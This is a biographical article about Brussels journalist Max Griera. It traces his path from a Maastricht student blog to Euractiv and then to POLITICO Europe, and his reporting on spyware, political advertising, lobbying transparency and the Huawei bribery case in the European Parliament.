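# Max Griera, EU politics reporter at Euractiv and POLITICO Europe

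## Education and reporting at Euractiv, to 2024

Max Griera is a journalist who covers European Union politics from Brussels. He wrote about EU politics and institutions for the news site Euractiv until 2024, when POLITICO Europe hired him to report on the European Parliament.

The European Parliament is the EU's directly elected assembly. Its members (MEPs) sit in political groups, which are alliances of like-minded national parties, such as the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). MEPs amend and adopt most EU laws together with the national governments, which meet in the Council of the EU. The right to propose laws normally belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which also enforces many of them. This division of labour causes many quarrels in Brussels, because the Commission can decline to draft a law even when a large majority of MEPs demands it.

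Euractiv is an online outlet for EU news and policy. El-Awdan's *ECA at Brussels*, an account of a student visit in November 2023, describes it as pro-European, with coverage of eight policy areas, offices in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, and journalists in many other cities. The company describes itself as "the leading online source for EU news and policy reporting" in EEC Poland's *René Moerland*, a conference biography of the chief executive who took over in January 2024. POLITICO Europe, the European edition of the American news organisation POLITICO, competes with Euractiv for much the same readers, many of whom work in or around the EU institutions.

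### From a student blog to The Capitals

Griera comes from Barcelona and studied at University College Maastricht, in the Netherlands, where he combined EU law, policy and sociology, as he told Helmelaid in *The ins and outs of working at a European news outlet*. Roush (2024), in *Politico Europe hires Griera as EU reporter*, describes his studies more briefly as EU law and sociology at Maastricht University.

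Griera did his first journalism for ECA Maastricht, an association that students interested in the EU set up in 2020. He joined early, and the association's *Board History* lists him as head of administration and founder of its blog, blue&yellow, in 2020/21, and as president in 2021/22. He told Helmelaid that he wanted to connect citizens with the institutions, and that he had seen plenty of EU coverage in the mainstream media but nothing written by students for students. The blog also gave aspiring journalists published work to show to employers.

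Griera also came to Euractiv through the association. It held an event on EU media with a correspondent of the Italian broadcaster Rai, a local reporter from Maastricht and Euractiv's director of human resources. Griera stayed in touch with the director, who helped him with his CV and later offered him a post in her department, subject to an interview with the chief executive. Before that, he had applied for 25 to 30 positions without getting an interview.

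Griera joined the company as an HR and office assistant. He screened applicants, guided new interns through their first hours, compiled figures on why staff joined and left, and organised parties for 150 to 200 people. Neither Helmelaid nor Roush gives his start date, and Griera mentioned no earlier newsroom job.

He moved to the editorial side on 27 February 2023. Helmelaid's interview gives the day without the year, but it must be 2023 because Griera was still a student president in 2021/22 and El-Awdan calls him a journalist at Euractiv in November 2023.

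His new post was on The Capitals, Euractiv's daily newsletter of political news from European capitals. It went out at eight in the morning with an article from each capital in the EU and neighbouring countries. Griera coordinated coverage of Spain and Portugal. During the day he called the correspondents there to ask what they wanted to cover, then took their ideas to a meeting with the other regional coordinators, where the team chose the stories. Afterwards he told the correspondents which angle the team wanted. He and his colleagues edited the articles, often for writers whose first language was not English. He also expected to write his own pieces on the two countries by talking to Spanish MEPs and Portuguese officials in Brussels.

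By the time Griera left, his job had grown beyond the two countries. In a July 2024 notice, Roush described him as a reporter on EU politics and institutions who also wrote for the newsletter and coordinated its correspondents.

### The proposal for a second spyware inquiry

This beat covered technology through political stories. On 30 October 2023 Euractiv reported that some MEPs wanted a second parliamentary inquiry into spyware, software that secretly gives an outsider access to a phone. Pitz's *EU-Abgeordnete erwägen zweiten Staatstrojaner-Ausschuss*, on the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, and The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Wants Further Spyware Investigation* both draw on that report and credit Euractiv, but neither names a reporter.

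The first inquiry originated in July 2021, when Amnesty International and a group of investigative journalists revealed that governments around the world had used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Targets in the EU included lawyers, journalists, national politicians and MEPs. In March 2022 the Parliament set up a committee of inquiry, known as PEGA, to establish whether anyone had broken or misapplied EU law in using Pegasus and similar spyware. It worked from April 2022 to May 2023. According to Pitz, the committee found, among other things, that 22 authorities in 14 member states had used Pegasus at some point.

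According to *Spyware*, the European Parliament's press release on the committee's final report, the committee condemned abuses in several member states and wanted to allow spyware only under strict conditions. The full Parliament adopted the recommendations on 15 June 2023. It found major breaches of EU law and maladministration in Poland and Hungary, and breaches in Greece. It judged Spain's legal framework to be broadly in order but in need of some reform.

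The Parliament wanted common EU standards for the use of spyware and the repeal of export licences that did not comply with EU law. It also asked for an EU Tech Lab to help people who feared their phones had been hacked. The Commission was to assess by 30 November 2023 whether member states met the conditions for using such software and to publish the result.

The Commission's reply, which Pitz published in full, offered no new legislation. It said the Commission was exploring a "non-legislative initiative" on common standards to clarify the boundary between EU law and national security. It also said that a tech lab might require a disproportionate amount of time and money, and that the Commission could not make decisions on export licences in place of the member states, which were responsible for them.

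MEPs on the civil liberties committee vented their anger in late October, at a meeting meant to cover the use of spyware in Greece and attacks on exiled journalists. Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal who had drafted PEGA's report, told Euractiv that the Commission was in effect saying "we're not going to do anything". She wanted a new committee before the European elections of June 2024 to keep up the pressure and look into new cases, of which there were many. Amnesty had just reported that someone had used the platform X to target dozens of people and institutions with Predator, a rival product, including the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. According to Pitz, the German MEP Katarina Barley also backed a second inquiry.

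Jeroen Lenaers, the EPP member who had chaired PEGA, also called the Commission's answer useless. But he and Juan Fernando López Aguilar, the Spanish Socialist who chaired the civil liberties committee, thought carrying out the existing recommendations should take priority over a new inquiry. Their case was reasonable, because PEGA had already established a great deal but the Commission was unwilling to act on it. A new inquiry could have gathered more evidence, but it could not have forced the Commission to propose a law. Finding enough supporters was a smaller obstacle. The European Conservative reported that an inquiry needed the backing of a quarter of the Parliament, then 177 of 705 MEPs.

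The underlying disagreement was over whether the Commission was unable to legislate or unwilling. The Commission relied on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states. Saskia Bricmont, a Green MEP, told Euractiv that the Commission did have the power and that "there is a lack of political will". The Commission's own reply partly supported her, because it cited the safeguards against spying on journalists in the European Media Freedom Act, a law the Commission had proposed under the EU's powers over the internal market. The EU could evidently legislate on at least part of the problem. It was unclear how far it could go, and national governments were then pressing for wide exceptions to those safeguards.

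There was no second inquiry before the elections. In November 2023 the Parliament passed a resolution criticising the lack of follow-up and asking for legislation without delay, by 425 votes to 108 with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Spyware* release. Lenaers's approach of pressing the Commission also achieved little. Agence Europe's *Spyware scandal* reports that he and other MEPs made the same complaint on 16 June 2025, two years after the recommendations. Later still, TNW's *Pegasus hack of the EU's own spyware investigator* reported that Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had confirmed that Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek member of the committee, was hacked with Pegasus twice, in October 2022 and March 2023, while PEGA was still at work. Nobody has identified the attacker.

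### The deal on political advertising

The second technology story of that autumn broke a week later. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach provisional political agreement* (2023) reports that negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments settled the main points of a regulation on political advertising shortly before midnight on 6 November 2023. The news reached readers the next day.

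Campaigns had moved largely online, where national rules written for posters and broadcasts worked badly, and several countries were drafting new ones. *Political advertising in the EU*, an overview by the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese, traces the demand for a law to the Brexit referendum and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns.

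The regulation requires political adverts to be labelled as such. Viewers must also be able to find out who paid for an advert and how much, which election or referendum it concerns, and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Online adverts and this information go into a public repository, so that journalists and researchers can look at a campaign as a whole. Without it, there may be no public record of an advert that only a few thousand selected people see on their phones.

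A platform may use personal data to target political adverts only if it collected the data from the person targeted and that person has given separate, explicit consent to this use. It may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation, even with consent. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political adverts. This last rule is hard to enforce because a foreign sponsor can try to pay through a company inside the EU.

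The Commission had wanted all this in place for the European elections of June 2024, but the talks took too long. Powell (2023), in *Landmark EU Deal on political Ads*, reported that the rules would start in 2025, and the official statements in IEU Monitoring's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2023) set the interval at 18 months after the law's entry into force. The regulation entered into force in April 2024 and, as forecast, most of it has applied since 10 October 2025, sixteen months after the elections. One provision did apply in time for them. It barred providers of advertising services from discriminating against sponsors from another EU country, which mattered to European parties that campaign across borders.

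### Immunity and languages

Most of the beat was unrelated to technology. In the same week as the advertising deal, the Parliament dealt with a request to lift the immunity of four Polish MEPs. Immunity protects MEPs from prosecution unless the Parliament lifts it. EUobserver's *Four Polish MEPs stripped of immunity over migrant-hate clip* names the four as Patryk Jaki, Tomasz Poręba, Beata Mazurek and Beata Kempa, and says they were accused of inciting hatred against Muslim immigrants during the 2018 local election campaign.

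According to Notes from Poland's *EU parliament strips Polish ruling party MEPs of immunity* (2023), the indictment in the case named twelve politicians from Law and Justice (PiS), then Poland's ruling party, under an article of the criminal code that carries up to three years in prison. A Warsaw district court found that the indictment had a valid legal basis but that it could not try sitting MEPs, so it asked the Parliament to lift their immunity. The Parliament voted to do so on 9 November 2023, without ruling on their guilt.

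In a smaller story, *EU Parliament continues sidelining Irish Gaelic and Maltese languages*, Griera wrote about an exception to the European Parliament's language rules. MEPs have the right to speak in any official EU language, with interpretation into the others, and the Parliament draws up its documents in all of them. The exception lets the Parliament fall short of these requirements where it cannot find enough interpreters or translators. It was due to lapse at the end of the 2019–2024 term, but the Parliament's *Decision extending Rule 168 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure* extended it for another five years, on the ground that qualified Irish translators would remain scarce.

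The dispute over Maltese was about interpretation. Cyrus Engerer, a Labour MEP from Malta who put Griera's article on his website, complained that a meeting chaired by Metsola, who is also Maltese, had agreed not to have Maltese interpreted into all the other languages in the next term. MaltaToday's *Labour MEP slams Metsola over failure to ensure Maltese translation* quotes him as saying that the Parliament had provided this at every meeting in the current term. The dispute continued after Griera left Euractiv. In March 2026 The Journal, an Irish news site, reported that the Irish MEP Cynthia Ní Mhurchú intended to raise the exception for Irish with Metsola. The exception will stand until 2029 unless the Parliament revisits it.

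## Covering the European Parliament for POLITICO, from 2024

On 15 July 2024 Roush reported that POLITICO Europe had hired Griera to cover the European Parliament. The newly elected Parliament began its five-year term with its first sitting the next day.

No later announcement of a new title or team has turned up, and Griera was still covering the Parliament two years later. *EU Parliament chief seeks probe into Russia-friendly lawmaker* (Griera, 2026), published on 16 June 2026, is about the Luxembourg MEP Fernand Kartheiser.

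He wrote articles, many of them with colleagues, and items for two newsletters. Brussels Playbook is POLITICO's daily morning newsletter on EU politics, and EU Influence covers lobbying and transparency in Brussels. Searches found no articles under his byline on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, or on AI tools inside the Parliament.

### Meetings with lobbyists and foreign officials

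In January 2025, Griera's newsletter work covered a plan to make the Parliament's senior staff declare their meetings with lobbyists and foreign officials. In *More transparency ahead for EU Parliament staff* (2025), The Good Lobby, a group that campaigns for more open lobbying, credits POLITICO with revealing the draft plan.

MEPs already had their own transparency rules. The plan extended the idea to the permanent administration, whose managers are unelected but also have contact with outside interests. It was part of a 14-point reform that followed Qatargate, which broke in December 2022 over allegations that Qatar and other states had paid for influence in the Parliament.

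The plan was still at an early stage. Bion reports in *MEPs considering extending transparency measures to European Parliament staff in “management” positions* that the Parliament's Bureau asked on 20 January for consultations with the staff committees and the data protection officer. The Bureau, which consists of the president and vice-presidents, runs the Parliament's internal affairs and would make the final decision. It adopted the rules on 5 May 2025, and they took effect on 1 September.

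The final text, which the European Parliament (2025) published in July, applies to managers from the secretary-general down to team leaders. They may hold scheduled meetings with lobbyists on parliamentary business only if the lobbyists have joined the EU's transparency register, a public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy. They must also declare these meetings within 30 days, and the Parliament then publishes the declarations. Foreign officials do not have to join the register, but managers must declare meetings with them too. This covers regional authorities, embassies and trade envoys as well as national governments.

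A declaration gives the manager's name and function, the date and place of the meeting, and the report, resolution or other parliamentary business discussed. It identifies the people the manager met only by organisation, function or interests, not by name.

Managers also do not have to publish what anyone said. The Commission had gone further the previous December, when, according to The Good Lobby, it required 1,500 of its officials to publish minutes of their lobbying meetings, with the main arguments and conclusions. Minutes let people compare a lobbyist's requests with the text that later emerges, which is much harder with only a date and an organisation's name.

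Staff below team leader are exempt, even though they may work on the same files. Political groups can choose whether to apply the rules to their own staff, and The Good Lobby expected their decisions to differ. This is a large gap, because group staff advise MEPs on amendments and votes and so are obvious people for lobbyists to approach.

The rules also exempt spontaneous and social encounters, public debates, and meetings on the programme of an official Parliament body. Exempting chance meetings is understandable, since filing a form after every corridor conversation would be tedious, but it relies on managers being honest about which meetings they arranged in advance.

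The rules also exempt meetings whose disclosure would endanger someone's life, safety or liberty, such as a foreign dissident's. The same clause allows secrecy for "other compelling reasons", which the rules do not define. The manager must still declare the meeting internally, and the secretary-general decides whether to publish it. If the meeting is the secretary-general's own, the Parliament's president decides. The Parliament has until September 2027 to carry out a required evaluation of the system.

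### Elon Musk and the Parliament

Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, was a major subject in Brussels that January. He had backed the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) before Germany's February 2025 election and hosted its leader in a conversation on X. Griera's reporting on Musk that month included a profile of Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber elected to the Parliament as an independent in 2024.

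Panayiotou had first become famous for hugging Musk. In the AFP report *'Mini-Musks' channel tech titan in EU Parliament*, De Calan (2025) called Panayiotou doubtless Musk's biggest fan in the Parliament, though far from the only one. Many other MEPs were angry that Musk supported the German far right and accused EU regulators of censorship.

The two camps wrote rival letters. On 16 January, according to Fortune (2025), 38 MEPs complained to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen about Musk's "interference" in the German campaign and, earlier, in Ireland. They also addressed the letter to Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath, the commissioners for technology and justice.

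The Parliament scheduled a debate for the following week on enforcing EU rules to protect democracy on social media against foreign interference, though Musk was its "unspoken target", in De Calan's words. The rules were those of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including to elections and public debate.

The broader title had a practical advantage, because the legal question is how a platform operates, for example whether its recommendation system creates a risk to an election that the company has failed to deal with. Politicians and businessmen are free to support foreign parties, and the Act does not forbid a platform's owner to do so. MEPs could not settle the legal question themselves, because the Commission supervises the largest platforms under the Act, but they could publicly press it to act. Fortune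 reported that Virkkunen was expected to attend.

### Did the Commission pay green groups to lobby?

In February 2025 Griera fact-checked the claim that the Commission had paid environmental NGOs to lobby. The Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf had started the dispute over their EU funding the month before, after seeing the contract for a grant to the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), an umbrella organisation of about 185 green groups.

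According to Brussels Signal's *EC paid shadow lobby to promote own green policies* (2025), De Telegraaf reported that the contract required the EEB to provide at least 16 examples of the Parliament making green legislation more ambitious because of the EEB's lobbying. The EEB was also supposed to promote the Nature Restoration Law, a contested law on repairing damaged ecosystems, and €700,000 was to go towards steering the farming debate in a greener direction.

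The EPP took this further, claiming that the Commission had instructed NGOs to lobby MEPs for particular parts of the Green Deal, von der Leyen's programme of climate and environmental laws, according to Euronews' *European Commission goes on the offensive in NGO accusations case* (2025). If this was true, the Commission was using public money to covertly pressure the parliament that is supposed to hold it to account.

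The Commission's first response helped its critics. After the newspaper's report, Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for the budget and the fight against fraud, said it was "inappropriate to enter into agreements that require NGOs to lobby MEPs", and admitted that this had happened. By April he seemed to be saying the opposite. In a written reply to the Parliament, *Answer given by Mr Serafin on behalf of the European Commission* (Serafin, 2025), he stated that the Commission "did not instruct nor require" NGOs to lobby MEPs.

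Much of the contradiction comes from how the grants work. The money came from LIFE, the EU's funding programme for the environment and climate. The Commission publishes a call for proposals, which according to Serafin does not require lobbying. An NGO then writes its own work programme for the policy areas in the call. If it wins a grant, the programme becomes an annex to the agreement, which contractually obliges the NGO to carry out the programme and the Commission to pay.

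So a contract could oblige an NGO to lobby even though the NGO had proposed the lobbying itself. The wording De Telegraaf found is good evidence that the Commission accepted lobbying as part of the work it was funding, but much weaker evidence that the Commission ordered it. To show that the Commission ordered it, the EPP would have needed evidence from before the contract was signed, such as a message from an official asking an applicant to add a target or support a particular law.

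The recipients denied any such contact. In a Q&A updated in October 2025, the European Environmental Bureau (2025) stated that NGOs with these grants dealt only with CINEA, the agency that manages them. It said they never dealt with the Commission's political leadership, or with civil servants working on specific policies, when submitting a work programme or signing an agreement. The EEB was defending its own funding, so this is not independent evidence, but its account of the procedure agrees with Serafin's.

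The EPP's factual claim was therefore weaker than its objection in principle. It is reasonable to think the Commission should not fund lobbying of the Parliament at all, whoever proposes it, and Serafin came close to conceding this in January. The usual counterargument is that companies can pay for lobbyists out of their profits and environmental groups cannot, so without grants MEPs would hear mostly from business. The Commission told Euronews in June that NGOs "play a crucial role in shaping, monitoring, and enforcing legislation" and were free to take their own positions.

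That statement was a reply to new allegations in a German newspaper. The newspaper reported, among other things, that Commission officials had commissioned an NGO to fight the trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur while their colleagues were promoting it. This fits badly with the idea that the Commission pays for support for its own policies. One department may have been working against another, as the newspaper suggested, or the NGO may have chosen its own campaigns.

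The dispute then moved from the newspapers into the Parliament itself. Bonini (2025) reported on 19 June 2025, in *EPP and the extreme right together again against the Green Deal*, that the EPP and the groups to its right had pushed through a working group to examine how the Commission had distributed money to environmental NGOs. The Socialists, liberals, Greens and radical left objected, complaining of a "witch-hunt climate".

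The Parliament is entitled to check how the Commission spends the EU budget, and Serafin had given it a reason to look at these contracts. But an inquiry limited to environmental groups could not show whether their grants were unusual, because it would not examine the contracts of other organisations that receive EU money. Focusing on environmental groups also suited parties that wanted to weaken the Green Deal.

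## Reporting on the Huawei bribery investigation, from 2025

In March 2025 Griera began reporting on a criminal investigation into lobbying by Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Belgian prosecutors suspect that people working for the company gave MEPs money and gifts in return for political support. The MEPs named below deny the allegations.

The case matters for technology policy because European operators were building 5G mobile networks in the early 2020s, partly with Huawei equipment. Suppliers also provide software updates and maintenance, so security officials worried that China could use Huawei to spy on the networks or disrupt them. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which studies foreign interference, the EU was considering limits on Huawei's role in its telecoms networks at the time of the suspected bribery. MEPs amend laws, vote on resolutions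 and write to commissioners, though they do not choose suppliers. If Huawei paid for any of this, politicians whom the Commission had reason to think independent were presenting it with a supplier's arguments.

### The raids of 13 March 2025

On 13 March, Belgian investigators had 21 addresses searched in Brussels, Flanders, Wallonia and Portugal, and police arrested several people. Griera covered the operation that day with POLITICO colleagues Antoaneta Roussi and Elisa Braun. *Huawei bribery scandal rocks EU Parliament* (Roussi, Braun and Griera, 2025) reported that the authorities had also sealed two offices in the Parliament, and quoted prosecutors on the suspected offences: active corruption (offering or paying bribes), forgery and money laundering. The prosecutors later added that Huawei would have benefited.

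Much of this came from official statements that other reporters had too. Roussi and colleagues also quoted a former Huawei lobbyist, who recalled "a huge pressure to reach out to lawmakers, especially coming from the U.S." The lobbyist presumably meant the American campaign to keep Huawei out of allied countries' networks. Such pressure would explain why the company lobbied so hard, but it is not evidence of bribery.

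Other outlets had the story before POLITICO. In *Belgium arrests suspects in bribery probe involving Huawei and European Parliament*, Petrequin (2025) cited an investigation by the Belgian newspaper Le Soir and other media into lobbyists working for Huawei. Brussels Signal's *New corruption scandal hits EP* (2025) also drew on the work of three other outlets.

Prosecutors alleged that MEPs accepted payments, meals, travel expenses and regular invitations to football matches in exchange for promoting "purely private commercial interests", according to *China's Huawei suspected of bribery in EU Parliament* (Counter, 2025). They thought this had been going on regularly since 2021. They also suspected that some of the money had been disguised as conference expenses and passed through intermediaries, according to *Belgian-Led Raids Target Huawei Bribery Scheme in EU Parliament* (OCCRP, 2025).

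OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, also cited media reports that the investigation had begun two years earlier with a tip from Belgian intelligence and concerned some 15 current and former MEPs. A police source told reporters that none of those detained was an MEP, and prosecutors had not yet asked the Parliament to lift anyone's immunity.

To make a bribery case over a dinner or a football ticket, prosecutors have to connect the gift to how an MEP used the office or promised to use it. In their statements on the day of the raids, they gave no specific example of such a connection.

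Huawei replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy towards corruption" and would talk to the authorities to understand the situation. Bacchi (2025) reported in *EU parliament bars Huawei lobbyists over graft probe* that the next day the Parliament barred the company's representatives from its premises and the Commission did the same.

The campaign group Transparency International EU also blamed the Parliament, accusing MEPs of responding to Qatargate with "weak and cosmetic reforms" (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2025, *New European Parliament corruption allegations*). It had wanted a ban on gifts, protection for whistleblowers and effective penalties. The disclosure rules for managers that followed in May did not cover gifts to MEPs.

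### The 2021 letter on 5G

Prosecutors charged five people within about a week of the raids. Four faced charges of bribery and participating in a criminal organisation, and the fifth faced a charge of money laundering, according to *EU Parliament shields MEPs from Huawei corruption probe* (Stan, 2026).

On 26 March, Griera and his POLITICO colleagues reported on the case again, this time on a letter about 5G that Huawei might have paid for. Eight MEPs had sent it in early 2021 to three commissioners, including Margrethe Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis. Mobile Europe's *Brussels expands probe into alleged bribery of MEPs and staff by Huawei* credits both POLITICO and the investigative site Follow the Money with reporting that prosecutors were investigating whether the company had made illegal payments to the signatories.

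The letter could help Huawei without naming it. In it, the MEPs objected to the "politicisation of the deployment of 5G technology" and dismissed security concerns as unsubstantiated. Brussels Signal had already described it, in its March coverage of the scandal, as an open letter against the "technological racism" of Europeans. The new information was that prosecutors suspected someone had paid for the letter.

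The Italian newspaper La Repubblica also reported this. heise online's *Brussels corruption affair surrounding Huawei* credits the newspaper with the story and gives its source as an arrest warrant. A warrant is good evidence of what investigators suspect, but it gives only their side of the case, before a trial has tested it. It is unclear which outlet published first, so POLITICO cannot be given sole credit.

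Five of the eight signatories told Euronews that they had received no payments or inducements to support the letter (Genovese, 2025, *MEPs who signed Huawei-linked 5G letter deny payments*). Signing the letter does not by itself prove that an MEP was paid, since an MEP can sincerely oppose restrictions on a Chinese supplier, for example because they make networks more expensive.

The letter turned out to be central to the case against its first signatory, Fulvio Martusciello, who leads the MEPs of the Italian party Forza Italia. The European Parliament's *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Fulvio Martusciello* (2026), its decision on whether he should keep his immunity, sets out the prosecutors' allegations. The prosecutors claim to have traced the letter from its drafting to its "dissemination, impact and invoicing". They allege that Martusciello was the main supporter of drafting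 it and received money through complex transactions meant to hide the arrangement.

The invoicing could turn a political letter into evidence of a crime if investigators can match a payment to the letter and show that Martusciello knew what the payment was for. The general list of gifts lacked that link. The decision does not give an amount. *Huawei Scandal* (2026), a statement by the German Green MEP Daniel Freund, puts the alleged payments to Martusciello and his staff at several thousand euros.

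Prosecutors also allege that Martusciello proposed pro-Huawei amendments to a competition policy resolution in early 2021 and, to win votes, helped students from his constituency attend the Huawei Academy. He denies any involvement. He said he was "completely unconnected to the allegations", according to Eunews' *Huawei case* (2026).

### The bugged box at Anderlecht's stadium

On 23 May 2025, POLITICO reported that Belgian investigators had bugged a corporate box Huawei used at the stadium of RSC Anderlecht, a Brussels football club. They had also eavesdropped on a leading Huawei lobbyist, including in his car, according to Lovin Malta's *Belgian Agents ‘Bugged Football Stadium’ To Spy On Huawei’s MEP Lobbying Attempts*.

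In March, prosecutors had already mentioned regular invitations to football matches, as Counter reported, but the surveillance was new information. Mezha's *Belgium tapped stadium to spy on Huawei lobbying in European Parliament* attributes the report to three sources familiar with the investigation. The club confirmed that Huawei had taken a private box for the 2024/25 season for about €50,000. Outlets in Malta, Ukraine and elsewhere repeated the story and credited POLITICO but did not confirm it independently, so their articles add little to the evidence from the three sources.

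The retellings differ on who planted the microphones. MaltaToday's *Anderlecht corporate box at centre of Huawei corruption probe bugged* names the police, while Commsrisk's *Belgium Bugged Huawei’s Lobbying of European Parliamentarians at Football Games* names national security agents. The difference could matter at a trial, where defence lawyers are likely to ask who made the recordings and on what authority.

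According to Lovin Malta, the surveillance contributed to the prosecutors' decision to ask the Parliament to lift several MEPs' immunity. It may have recorded invitations and conversations in 2024 and 2025, but it cannot have recorded the drafting of a letter in 2021. Investigators would need documents, bank records, witnesses or someone talking about it years later to establish how the letter was drafted.

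The Maltese Labour MEP Daniel Attard had been a guest in a corporate box at a match in September 2024. Italpress' *Malta, Labour MEP Daniel Attard requests immunity waiver amid Huawei probe* reports that he accepted an invitation passed on by his assistant, and that the host, whom prosecutors were now investigating, raised subjects related to Huawei during the match. Attard said he had not known the invitation was connected to the company. He and the host met again two weeks later in Strasbourg, and Attard said this meeting complied fully with the Parliament's rules. He denied wrongdoing and asked the Parliament to lift his immunity.

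Prosecutors later charged more people outside the Parliament. The European Conservative's *EU Cuts Huawei Lobby Ties Amid Corruption Scandal and Security Fears* puts the number at eight or more, including a senior Huawei executive in Europe. It also reports that the Commission extended its ban on contact with Huawei to associations and intermediaries representing the company. The Commission had hesitated, partly because a complete ban was legally complicated and partly because some of the EU institutions' infrastructure relied on Huawei products.

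### The requests to lift immunity

On 21 May 2025, Metsola announced requests to lift the immunity of five MEPs, according to The Malta Independent's *Request to lift Daniel Attard's parliamentary immunity announced in European Parliament* (2025). This was two days before the bugging story. The federal prosecutor had signed the requests on 16 April, and the Parliament took more than a year to decide on them.

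By then four requests remained. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that prosecutors had tried to lift the immunity of someone who turned out not to have been an MEP at the time of the alleged offence, which probably explains the missing request.

Attard's case contained another mistake. In September 2025 prosecutors sent the Parliament additional allegations against him, but they had confused him with another Daniel Attard, a lawyer and the mayor of Għasri in Malta. MaltaToday's *European Parliament upholds Daniel Attard's immunity effectively shutting down Huawei bribery probe* reports that they admitted the error. A passage from the legal affairs committee's report, which Attard quotes on his website in *The Truth Has Prevailed*, dates the correction to March 2026. Attard describes the whole request as based on mistaken identity, but according to the passage he quotes, the error affected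 the later allegations and deepened existing doubts about the original request.

On 3 June 2026 the committee recommended lifting Martusciello's immunity and rejecting the other three requests. POLITICO covered the vote. Stan drew on its article but wrongly reported that the full Parliament had voted to protect all four MEPs. The full Parliament did not vote until 16 June.

The Parliament then lifted Martusciello's immunity by 344 votes to 234, with 25 abstentions. Okaz reported that the ballot was secret. Τελόπουλος (2026) reported in *Huawei-gate*, on the Greek news site iefimerida, that the Parliament kept the immunity of the other three. They included Attard and Salvatore De Meo, another Forza Italia MEP.

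The European Parliament explained its refusal in *Request for the waiver of the immunity of Salvatore De Meo* (2026). Prosecutors originally alleged that De Meo had attended a dinner in Brussels on 25 June 2024, with seven other people, which a Huawei representative organised and the company paid for. They did not know how much it had cost. When the Parliament asked for more information, they alleged that he had received a gift at the dinner and that Huawei had invested in his constituency in exchange for his public support. They also said that he had praised Huawei's products in a promotional video. They specified the possible offence, passive bribery (accepting a bribe), only at this stage. De Meo denies involvement.

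The Parliament complained of a "flagrant scarcity of concrete elements" in the request and found that the later answers had not removed its doubts. It added that the uncertainty might even point to *fumus persecutionis*, a suspicion that a prosecution is meant to damage an MEP politically.

Daniel Freund thought the committee had misunderstood its job. He believed the Parliament should block only politically motivated prosecutions, of which he saw no sign, and leave the courts to judge the evidence. Refusing a request also makes it harder to collect the evidence that the Parliament says is missing.

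The Parliament had a fair point about the quality of the requests, and weak evidence was a better reason to refuse than a hidden political motive. An MEP cannot respond properly to an accusation that does not specify an offence, and prosecutors who mix up two people invite closer scrutiny. But the Parliament's suggestion of political persecution is hard to reconcile with its decision on Martusciello the same day, when it found no sign of persecution, partly because the request came from a wide investigation into many people. The request concerning De Meo came from the same investigation, and the two men belong to the same party.

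Belgian prosecutors can now proceed against Martusciello, though lifting his immunity is not a finding of guilt. Il Post's *Il Parlamento Europeo ha revocato l'immunità a Fulvio Martusciello di Forza Italia* (2026) reported on the day of the vote that neither Martusciello nor De Meo faced charges of specific offences. No later report of charges against either man, or of a trial in the case, has turned up. The other three keep their immunity while they remain MEPs, unless the Parliament grants a new request to lift it.
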